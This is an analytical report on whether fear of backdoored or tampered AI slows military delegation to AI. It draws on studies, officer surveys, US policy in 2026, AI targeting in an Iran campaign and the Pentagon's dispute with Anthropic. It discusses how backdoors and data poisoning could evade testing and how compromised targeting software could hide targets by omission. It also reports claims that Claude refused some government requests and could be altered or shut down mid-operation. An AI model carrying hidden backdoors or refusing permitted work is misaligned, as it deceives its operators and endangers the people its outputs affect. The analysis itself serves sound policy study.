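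In 2025 Horowitz and Kahn, joined by Laura Resnick Samotin, repeated the experiment on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. Across all trials with the easier images, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, against 9% for the civilians. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and the civilians 18%.

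Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44% of trials, but this is poor evidence that soldiers distrust AI. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the cadet changed an answer, and the number of trials suggests that the 44% includes cases where the cadet had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested, but in only 4.6% when they were told testing was still under way. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made almost no difference. The civilians hardly reacted to the information about testing. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is a sensible defence against ordinary errors, but it would not protect the cadets from a backdoor, because a backdoored model could pass extensive testing.

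Soldiers may be warier when lives are at stake. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, presents two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel who used a close replica of a real AI targeting system. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*, participants showed strong aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike risked heavy collateral damage. A larger possible loss also justifies more caution in the earlier calculation, but the loss in these strikes was harm to civilians, and soldiers can hesitate over that without suspecting that anyone has tampered with the software.

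Features that explained the AI's recommendations made the Israeli participants less averse to them and more thoughtful in judging them. This is good if the system is sound, but if an enemy has altered it, the explanations may also be false and could lead people to trust the system when they shouldn't.

People may also behave differently when researchers are watching. Early reports from Gaza described Israeli operators approving targets suggested by Lavender in as little as 20 seconds, which would suggest far more deference than the experiments found. Kahn and colleagues think reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept. If so, an officer's caution may matter less than the rules commanders set.

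### What senior officers want from AI

Senior officers have more influence over those rules. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, of the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, the group from which the United States draws its generals and admirals. Each officer rated nine imaginary AI systems used in a large war against an equal opponent (Lushenko, 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). The systems varied at random in nine ways, including their precision, their autonomy, the number of civilians killed and which other countries used them.

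On a scale from zero to one, officers' average trust was 0.59 for fully autonomous systems and 0.68 for systems that shared control with a person. They also trusted manual systems less than shared ones. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, with trust 0.31 lower at the highest death toll than at the lowest. International regulation raised trust by about 0.09. Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference, which is some evidence against the idea that officers trust AI more when a rival has it.

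The survey did not vary the risk of hacking or mention tampering, so officers had little reason to bring it up. One officer did, noting that if China had adopted the technology, it might also have developed counters that "could compromise the tech", but a single comment cannot show how common the worry is. The officers' preference for human control is consistent with fear of compromise, but they could equally have been thinking about accidents, law or accountability.

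Distrust may not lead to restraint. Lushenko (2023) warned in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* that officers may approve systems they distrust, and called this a serious problem. Premise 4 of the restraint argument, that doubtful leaders hold back, fails if officers treat distrust as one more risk to accept. A survey that measures only trust would then overstate how much doubt slows delegation. Researchers would also need to ask the same officers whether they would field the system.

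### Threats to automate nuclear launch

Besides allowing a faster response, automating nuclear launch might frighten opponents into backing down. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, tested this on two samples of the British public (800 and about 1,060 people) and on 117 members of the UK Parliament. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia invades Estonia and threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes with missiles or strike aircraft. President Vladimir Putin keeps control of the launch decision in one version, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian sensors detect the intervention.

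In the first public sample, reading about the automated system raised people's estimates of the chance that Russia would respond to NATO intervention with a nuclear attack by about 12 percentage points. It raised their estimates of the chance of an accidental launch by more than 13 points. Among the politicians, automation barely changed estimates of a deliberate attack (39% in both versions, after rounding) or an accident (28% against 26%), but it made them about nine points less likely to support intervening.

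Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that politicians may have more faith than the public in the testing a government would do before switching on such a system. If that is right, the people who would decide on delegation worry less about the machine than ordinary citizens do. But the politicians were answering a question about accidents with a Russian system, so their answers are weak evidence of whether they would fear a planted flaw in a British one.

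The experiments measured how people react to an enemy's automated threat, and participants did not have to decide whether to automate. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) judge that most leaders are unlikely to automate launch, and they list hacking among the reasons, along with malfunctions and people's tendency to trust computers too much. They also see an obstacle to using automation as a threat. A government could prove its system was real by showing the code, but it would be very reluctant to do so in case the enemy found a weakness. Fear of compromise therefore makes automation less useful as a threat, because an opponent who doubts the system exists has less reason to back down.

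### How to test the claim directly

A direct test would give people reason to suspect the AI system itself and ask how much authority they would give it. Serving officers or officials could act as the staff of a country at risk of invasion and choose whether an AI system for air defence may only advise, may fire unless someone stops it, or may fire on its own. Each increase in authority would bring a stated gain in speed, so more cautious choices would mean a slower response.

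The most important comparison would be between tampering and ordinary error. Some participants would read that inspectors see a 5% chance that an enemy has planted a backdoor that would disable the system in the decisive battle. Others would read about a 5% chance that a software fault would do the same. Equal rates of delegation would mean that any restraint came from doubts about reliability in general, while a lower rate in the first group would mean that fear of tampering had an effect of its own.

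Other versions could replace the 5% with a vague rumour, which is closer to what real governments hear, or add that the rival has already let its own system fire on its own authority. If news of the rival's choice removed the restraint, fear of compromise would do little to slow a race. Another version could make the human chain of command equally doubtful, to test whether people then prefer the machine, as some of the war-game teams did.

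Such a study would need to be large. Suppose 60% of participants normally let the system fire without approval. With 25 teams in each group, about as many as in the second crisis of the cyber-nuclear game, researchers could reliably detect a fall to 20%, but they would need about 170 teams in each group to detect a fall to 45%. A survey of individual officers could reach that number, since the Israeli experiments recruited more than 2,000 people. A smaller war game could then check whether teams under pressure make the same choices.

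## Have armed forces held back from AI because they doubt its integrity?

Surveys and war games can only suggest what leaders would do, but armed forces have already had to decide how far to trust AI. Doubts about its integrity could have no effect on that decision, or could lead them to delay a system while someone checks it, choose a more trusted supplier, or limit what the system may do without a person's approval. Only the last of these is full restraint, although a long enough delay would have much the same effect.

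### American policy in 2026

On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, to become an "AI-first" force. In his memorandum (Department of War, 2026), he called military AI a race and told officials that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system does what its operators intend, so imperfect alignment would include a planted loyalty as well as many faults that involve no tampering. The unclassified text does not mention backdoors or poisoned data, but the memorandum also has a classified annex.

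Hegseth also cut the time available for inspection. He wanted the forces to have the newest AI models within 30 days of public release, and made this a main criterion for choosing vendors. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said that barriers in testing and security approval were "now treated as operational risks". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, counted security approvals among the "bureaucratic roadblocks" to putting advanced models on classified networks, according to DefenseScoop. Yet these tests and approvals would give inspectors a chance to find a hidden compromise.

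The 30-day rule could hurt an attacker too, since frequent replacement leaves less time to use a backdoor unless the new model inherits it. But inspectors would have to start again every few weeks. Jordan Kane and Hamza Chaudhry (2026) argue in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that when nobody has worked out how a model fails, operators learn to distrust it and bypass it in the field. Haste could therefore also lead to the disuse that Hegseth wants to avoid.

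The board cannot waive laws. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, Courtney discusses the 30-day rule alongside binding requirements in the defence act for fiscal year 2026. That act required the Pentagon to write a security policy for AI that covers model tampering and supply-chain attacks, and to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. The US Navy had already told its personnel in January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, citing security and ethical concerns about the model's origin. Here the US military clearly turned to other suppliers out of distrust, but the choice was easy because American companies sold models that were at least as good.

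On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which deals with integrity much more directly than Hegseth's strategy. Trump ordered agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company or adversary could, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that the forces depend on. A contract can stop a supplier from openly changing a model, but it can't stop a foreign spy on the supplier's staff. Trump asked for standard testing methods and basic security practices within 120 days. In the same memorandum he ordered faster adoption and the removal of "unnecessary barriers".

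Kane and Chaudhry complain that he made no office responsible for assurance and directed no money to it. This is a little harsh, since he told the Director of National Intelligence and the Pentagon, acting through the head of the NSA, to write the testing methods. But someone also needs the staff and time to run the tests.

A week later a Democratic senator, Ruben Gallego, made a version of the restraint argument in a letter to Hegseth. Gallego (2026) feared that an enemy might manipulate hastily fielded systems into killing allied troops or civilians, so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to American forces. An attacker could achieve this with one well-chosen incident, without defeating the United States in battle. Gallego asked how the Pentagon was balancing speed against the risk of manipulation and what safeguards it had, but he did not ask for a halt.

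Trump had given Hegseth until early September, 90 days, to update Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December. According to the Congressional Research Service, the 2023 rules require tests in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The Pentagon must test a weapon again if machine learning changes how it operates, so a weapon that received a new model every month would need new tests every month. The directive covers only weapons, which presumably leaves out software that just recommends targets.

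Spending is a better guide to priorities than policy language. According to Army Times' *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*, the administration asked Congress for $55 billion for the group that develops autonomous weapons, up from $225 million the year before. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the administration also proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's independent testing office by two-thirds. A Senate committee wanted to give that office the job of checking autonomous weapons against adaptive enemies. The new Autonomous Warfare Command is due to start operating by 1 October 2027. The early deadlines that Vincent lists concern its commander, career fields and legal powers, not testing or security.

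The Pentagon missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects. Kane and Chaudhry note that the Pentagon has not commented on the projects' status. Security checks could have caused the delay, but it could equally have been caused by contracts, staffing or software that did not work.

### AI targeting in the Iran campaign

The air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 showed how much the United States was already willing to rely on AI. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the system, which grew out of Project Maven, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was about ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. In Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*, Stanley puts the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days.

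The first day's rate works out to one target every 86 seconds, and the campaign average to about 340 targets a day. An officer did not necessarily have only 86 seconds for each decision, because many people worked at once and planners had presumably prepared some targets in advance.

Maven combines satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and other sources on one map. In 2024 the version at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. The software then proposes aircraft or other weapons for a strike, which a user can compare by time, distance and fuel. According to Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders could also use Claude, Anthropic's language model, to generate lists of targets ranked by strategic importance. After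 a strike, the system could review the damage and produce a new list within minutes.

People still checked the AI's object labels, selected a target, chose among the proposed ways to attack it, and ordered the strike. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, according to RTÉ. Maven was therefore a decision support system, and the United States did not formally delegate the decision to attack.

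Final approval is weak protection against some kinds of tampering, though. An officer can reject a false target on the list but cannot approve a real one that the software has left out. Compromised software could protect an enemy's best missile batteries by ranking them low. Checking for omissions would require analysts to search the same data without the software, but Maven's appeal is that it needs far fewer analysts. CSIS cites an exercise in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell with more than 2,000.

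An American strike on the first day showed how bad data can get past human review. The missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary military assessment found that intelligence maps still did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school. The building had gone onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than the new technology. Nobody has suggested that an enemy altered the maps, but reviewers who miss an honest mistake in a database could also miss a false entry planted by an enemy.

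The military effectively took the Patriot system offline after it shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, but Maven kept spreading. By September all the American combatant commands (the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as nuclear forces) were using it, and the Pentagon was extending it to logistics and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026). Stanley told a conference in May, "My biggest fear is really not the adversary at this point," because he was worried about having enough computing power to meet demand. He was speaking about capacity, so the remark is not a considered judgment of the enemy threat, but it does suggest that limited computing power was holding the Pentagon back.

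Stanley defended keeping people involved by saying that humans and machines both make mistakes, but that a team of both makes fewer. He was talking about ordinary error and did not mention sabotage.

The Pentagon excluded Anthropic during the year in a dispute over limits on how the military could use Claude. By May it had cleared eight AI vendors for its most secret networks, up from one. Emil Michael, the official in charge of research and engineering, said the Pentagon would never again be "single-threaded" on one model. His concern was losing access to AI. Having several vendors could also reduce the risk that one backdoor affects everything, if the Pentagon runs their models side by side.

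Elon Musk's xAI was another supplier. Stanley said in a sworn statement that Maven used a government version of xAI's Grok model, and eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* links Grok to 2,000 strikes. Less than a year earlier, users had found the public version looking up Musk's opinions. The government version may never have done this, but the episode did not keep Grok out of targeting.

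### A warning about the networks

Six months after the campaign began, Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the defence of the Pentagon's networks, gave a much more worried account of their security in a speech on 10 September, reported in *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). He said that the military had put off maintaining its networks and data for three decades, and compared this with neglecting a tank or a ship. AI lets attackers cause serious harm by chaining together minor flaws that defenders used to ignore. He said that zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that defenders do not yet know about, had increased tenfold.

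Military AI runs on these networks. An attacker who gets in could alter the data a model reads or the instructions it receives, even if the model itself is not compromised. *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026) reports that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's service for everyday AI use, had reached 1.7 million users by September, and warns that each new connection, login and stored file gives attackers another possible way in. *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that fewer than half of the department's employees were using AI in June. Some of the others may distrust it, but many probably had no need for it.

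Stanton did limit delegation, saying he would not let anyone release an AI agent on his network unless they understood what it was doing. An agent might change a setting and cut off the radio of an infantryman under fire, which he called an unacceptable risk. His example was an accident, but the rule might also help against tampering, because operators who understand an agent are more likely to notice when it behaves strangely. Stanton also said the military must automate its cyber defence, since people are too slow against AI attacks, and the Army already had a team building agents to do this. So his limit depends on training and may disappear as operators learn.

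### China

Chinese officers and defence researchers have written about tampering for years. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University reviewed dozens of their journal articles. The writers worried that an enemy could hack military networks or corrupt the data AI systems depend on, and that commanders would be unable to trust or explain the results. They also complained about more ordinary problems, such as too little good data and inadequate testing. Most treated all these problems as obstacles to overcome, and some may have been arguing for research money.

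More recent statements give several reasons for caution. Around the end of 2024, the army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, argued that AI should assist commanders but not replace them, because a machine lacks originality and nobody can hold it accountable. In July 2025 the paper warned that humanoid robots might kill indiscriminately and so bring legal and moral condemnation. Neither argument depends on tampering. The next month the Ministry of State Security, a civilian intelligence agency, addressed that risk more directly, warning that false text making up just 0.01% of a model's training data could increase harmful output by 11.2%.

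The American chipmaker Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with American limits on exports to China. The United States blocked sales in April 2025, then announced in July that it would allow them again. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the chip. The regulator noted that members of the US Congress wanted exported chips to report their location, and claimed that the technology to track Nvidia's chips and shut them down remotely was already mature. Nvidia said that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and China published no evidence of any. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials had urged companies to avoid the H20, especially for government and national security work.

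Fear of tampering could explain this, and the proposals in Congress gave China some grounds for it. But China also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, and the accusation gave it leverage in trade talks. The alleged functions mainly threatened availability and secrecy rather than integrity. A remote shutdown, for example, would stop a data centre but would not make a targeting model spare enemy aircraft.

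The Chinese army's purchases suggest that its distrust of American technology has limits. Reuters reviewed Chinese research papers, patents and procurement records in October 2025 and found that the military and its affiliates were still using and seeking Nvidia chips. Researchers connected to the army had earlier built an intelligence tool from Llama, a model that the American company Meta offers for download. Reuters also found a move towards domestic AI, including about a dozen army tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek. In February 2025 the state arms maker Norinco presented a military vehicle that used DeepSeek to drive itself. CSET studied nearly 3,000 AI contract notices from 2023 and 2024 and found that many of the army's suppliers were private companies and universities outside the traditional defence industry. Using them gives the army more technology to choose from but also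 more suppliers to vet.

In China, distrust has contributed to a switch of suppliers, which is still incomplete. There is no public case of a Chinese military AI programme slowing because its managers suspected tampering. Such a case might well stay secret, but it would then have little effect on rivals, because American planners would not see the restraint.

### Israel, Russia and Britain

Israel's test of its Lavender system could detect error but probably not sabotage. According to the Israeli magazine +972, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom the system had marked as militants, and judged about 90% of the results correct. The army then approved wide use of its lists, about two weeks into the war in Gaza. The Israeli military disputes this account and describes Lavender as a database that helps analysts compare sources. If the magazine is right, Israel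 knowingly accepted an error rate of about one in ten. A random sample would also probably miss a backdoor that protects a handful of important people, because it would be unlikely to include them.

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off some cloud and AI services to an Israeli military intelligence unit over mass surveillance of Palestinians. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved its data and planned to use Amazon instead, so this dispute too led to a new supplier. The Israeli military is not known to have suspected that Microsoft had altered anything.

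Russia has taken a greater risk with the V2U, a drone that reportedly finds and strikes targets without a link to an operator. Ukrainian military intelligence reported in 2025 that the drone's AI runs on an Nvidia module in a Chinese minicomputer. President Putin had ordered state bodies to stop using foreign software in critical infrastructure by 2025, so his government does worry about foreign technology. But it still built one of its most autonomous weapons around a chip designed in the United States, which was Ukraine's largest military supplier at the start of the war. Russia has no domestic chip as good, and losing one drone does little harm. In the earlier calculation, these two facts would make a high chance of compromise acceptable.

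Britain has put more emphasis on rules. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued a directive on "dependable" AI that requires project teams to deal with safety and security throughout a system's life. Seven months later the government's defence review called for a network linking sensors and weapons, with AI to speed up targeting, by 2027. The directive has not visibly delayed that plan. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London think tank RUSI, warns that as AI tools spread through armed forces they come to seem normal, and speed may take priority over human consideration.

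### Nuclear command

Armed forces have held back from AI most clearly in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Jack Shanahan, a retired American general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, does not oppose military AI, but he argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that launch decisions must stay with people. He found no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. Several governments have also promised to keep humans in control of launches.

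The promise still leaves room for AI to inform nuclear decisions. In March 2025 General Anthony Cotton, then commander of American nuclear forces, told the Senate that his command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. The Senate committee's 2026 draft would forbid AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that the draft omits Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets. A president could therefore make the decision alone but rely on AI for much of the information behind it.

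Shanahan fears hidden compromise, but he has other worries. Enemy manipulation or a flaw in one model could produce errors that spread through connected systems, and people under stress might trust the machine too much. Several models working together might behave in ways nobody predicted. He also thinks a decision of this kind requires moral judgment, which he believes machines cannot replicate.

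Any one of these reasons would be enough to keep AI out of the launch decision. The acceptable chance of compromise calculated earlier was too small for any current inspection to establish, so a leader could refuse to delegate without suspecting any particular enemy. But leaders also withhold this power from loyal generals, so they would probably withhold it even from a machine that had passed a perfect inspection. The absence of AI from launch decisions is consistent with the restraint argument, but it cannot show that fear of tampering is the cause.

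Systems close to nuclear command allow a better comparison, which suggests that the wish to keep the decision in human hands matters more than doubts about integrity. A leader gives up no authority by letting AI sort intelligence or look for missile launchers, but a compromised system could still mislead the leader in a crisis. If fear of compromise were the main reason for restraint, armed forces should be cautious about these uses too. Shanahan instead considers it "all but certain" that AI will enter systems that influence nuclear decisions indirectly. Strategic Command, which controls American nuclear forces, uses Maven, although Defense One describes the use there and at other combatant commands as analysis of intelligence and operations data.

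Integrity may matter more in the older technical parts of the system. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and any new software has to work with the others and meet strict standards. Officials may be keeping AI out of these systems because they cannot certify it, which would include ruling out a hidden backdoor. If so, they are delaying its use, and the delay could end when testing improves.

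Shanahan worries mainly that leaders may not know when AI has shaped what they are told. He wants American officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. A president who distrusted the software could then at least ask what the analysts concluded without it.

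## What did the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic show about fear of a supplier?

In March 2026 the Pentagon officially cited possible tampering as a reason for removing an AI model from its systems. That makes its dispute with the American company Anthropic the closest public case to the restraint argument. Two federal courts have since examined the decision under different laws and reached opposite results. The lawsuits also made internal memos and emails public, so the reasoning behind the decision is unusually easy to follow.

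### From a contract to a ban

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history of the dispute in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 signed an agreement with it worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them or see how the military was using the model.

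In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon's negotiator, Emil Michael, that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI would make possible. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

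Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors. He said he would designate Anthropic a supply chain risk if it did not accept his terms by 5 p.m. on 27 February. Or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without restrictions, on the grounds that the company was essential to national security. Nobody disputes that he did not mention Claude being insecure or open to tampering in the meeting.

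Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Both gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase out Claude. The air campaign against Iran began on 28 February, and commanders could use Claude to draw up target lists for it.

### The memorandum and Anthropic's reply

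Michael wrote the justification on 2 March, the next business day. In four pages he raised several fears. Anthropic could disable Claude, or change its behaviour mid-operation, if the company thought the military had crossed one of its red lines. The model might "drift", or get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. And because AI models are hard to inspect, the military would be running a "black box" that might contain "hidden biases or backdoors". Only the last fear clearly involves hidden compromise, while a shutdown in battle would be a loss of availability.

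Michael's evidence was mostly about Anthropic's attitude. He cited its insistence on restrictions and its "increasingly hostile" press statements. He also claimed that it wanted to approve operations, and later explained that its leaders had told the Pentagon to call them if it needed an exception to a red line. He complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts press reports that Anthropic had raised concerns with the software company Palantir about the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object.

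Government lawyers also pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version of Claude, which has more safeguards than the version for national security users. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. That week the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all Pentagon systems within 180 days.

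Anthropic replied that a deployed Claude model is static. Once the company delivers a model to the Pentagon or a contractor, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or read what users type. It also cannot send small updates, as a maker of ordinary software could, so it has to train a replacement model, and the Pentagon decides when to install it. Before installation, the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each version themselves, using prompts that imitate real tasks.

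The government produced no evidence against this account, and its argument changed. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael said it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risks in new versions. Government lawyers then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" model, and told Lin that access to deployed models was not the Pentagon's "true concern".

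The new argument is technically much stronger than the old one, because a static model can still contain a backdoor when it is delivered, and tests can miss it. Lin relied on the Pentagon's testing partly because the government had offered no evidence that the testing was inadequate. The Pentagon had also begun auditing its Claude models for malicious changes, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any.

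But the new argument applies to every AI supplier. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model, so its case against Anthropic in particular rested on distrust of the company.

### Two courts and two definitions

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and the company had to challenge the designations in separate courts. The laws define the term differently, which explains much of the difference between the rulings.

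| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Origin of the law | 2010 | 2018 |
| Who may pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | "Manipulate" a product, even with good motives |
| Why the Pentagon acted, according to the court | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

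Congress passed the first law because it feared that enemies would slip malicious parts or code into military systems through global supply chains. Lin concluded that the law covers covert acts, while Anthropic had argued openly about contract terms. She found no "articulable basis" for believing that the company would sabotage its model. The Pentagon had also broken its own rules, which required its under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk. Michael assessed it instead, while he was still negotiating with the company. The law also required officials to consider milder measures, but the record described none that they had considered.

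Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public statements, and that the government had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to replace Claude with another supplier's product through ordinary procurement.

The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit took a broader view under the second law. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the definition depends on what a supplier does to its product, not on why. He had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but the company trains Claude not to do certain things, and that could deny the military a function it needs. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the judges observed that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Katsas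 also took seriously the risk that an overly constrained model could shut down and cause an operation to fail, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (Reuters, 2026).

Anthropic's point about static models did not persuade the majority. Katsas reasoned that the Pentagon will want new versions because it cannot rely on AI "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes the behaviour of each one. This describes a military's dependence on an AI developer well. An army that wants the newest model every few months has to trust the developer again each time, whereas a gun maker has little influence over a rifle it has already sold.

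Katsas said he had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law, but the two courts disagree about motive. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, not for the company's views on AI safety. The majority also left the balancing of military risks largely to the president and Hegseth, so its ruling is better evidence of who gets to judge the risk than of how large the risk was.

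The military can test for refusals that a supplier announces and plan around them, so most of what the majority described is not a hidden compromise. The majority did not need to find that anyone had planted a backdoor or was likely to. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks would be equally true of the models that replaced Claude.

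Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", so she read "manipulate" as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion. She thought Congress did not intend the law to apply to a contractor that was honest and upfront about its restrictions. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would also have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

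On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta and other former security officials supported the request (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* describes their filings). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The second designation stays in force unless a court decides otherwise.

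### Was the fear sincere?

Officials did several things that are hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. The clearest example is Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act, because a government that suspected a company of planting backdoors would be unlikely to force it to supply more software. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an "unacceptable" threat, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a new contract. In April, senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said that the National Security Agency and NASA had started using it.

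Meeting Hegseth's ultimatum would also not have protected the Pentagon against a backdoor. If Anthropic had signed by the deadline, the Pentagon would have had permission to use Claude for anything lawful, but the model would have been the same. The government later argued that Anthropic might secretly change Claude's behaviour whatever the contract said. If the government had feared this in February, a signature would have given it no reason to drop the threat.

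The six-month phase-out is weaker evidence of whether the Pentagon feared its supplier. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic argued that the Pentagon was contradicting itself by demanding months more of Claude while banning contractors from using it. But armed forces often keep equipment they distrust until they have a replacement, and the US military was about to start a major air campaign.

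The case that officials sincerely feared losing control is stronger. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a vendor creates real uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses of something a mission depends on. An analysis in Lawfare found serious legal faults in the designation but accepted that Claude raised some concerns about the vendor's reliability. A commander does not want to discover during an operation that the software will refuse an order, or that using it would breach a contract.

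Anthropic's strong convictions could also give it a motive to build secret limits into its models, so its public objections might justify slightly more suspicion. But a company planning to sabotage its customer would do better to sign the contract and avoid attention. If fear of hidden loyalties had guided the Pentagon's choice of suppliers, the discovery that Grok consulted Musk's opinions should have mattered more than an argument over contract terms.

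The most plausible reading is that officials did not want a supplier to have a veto, and cited the possibility of backdoors when they needed a legal reason to exclude Anthropic. Lin went further and found that they wanted to make an example of a critic. They may have had both motives. Neither is a fear that someone had secretly altered the model, so the case supports premise 4 of the restraint argument much less than the memorandum's wording suggests.

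### Less AI, or a different supplier?

The Pentagon responded to the dispute by looking for substitutes, as in most of the earlier cases, rather than by using less AI. By May it had eight approved vendors for its most secret networks. Competition may have made the decision easier. Hegseth had told Amodei that other vendors were available, and he would have had much less leverage if Claude had been the only capable model.

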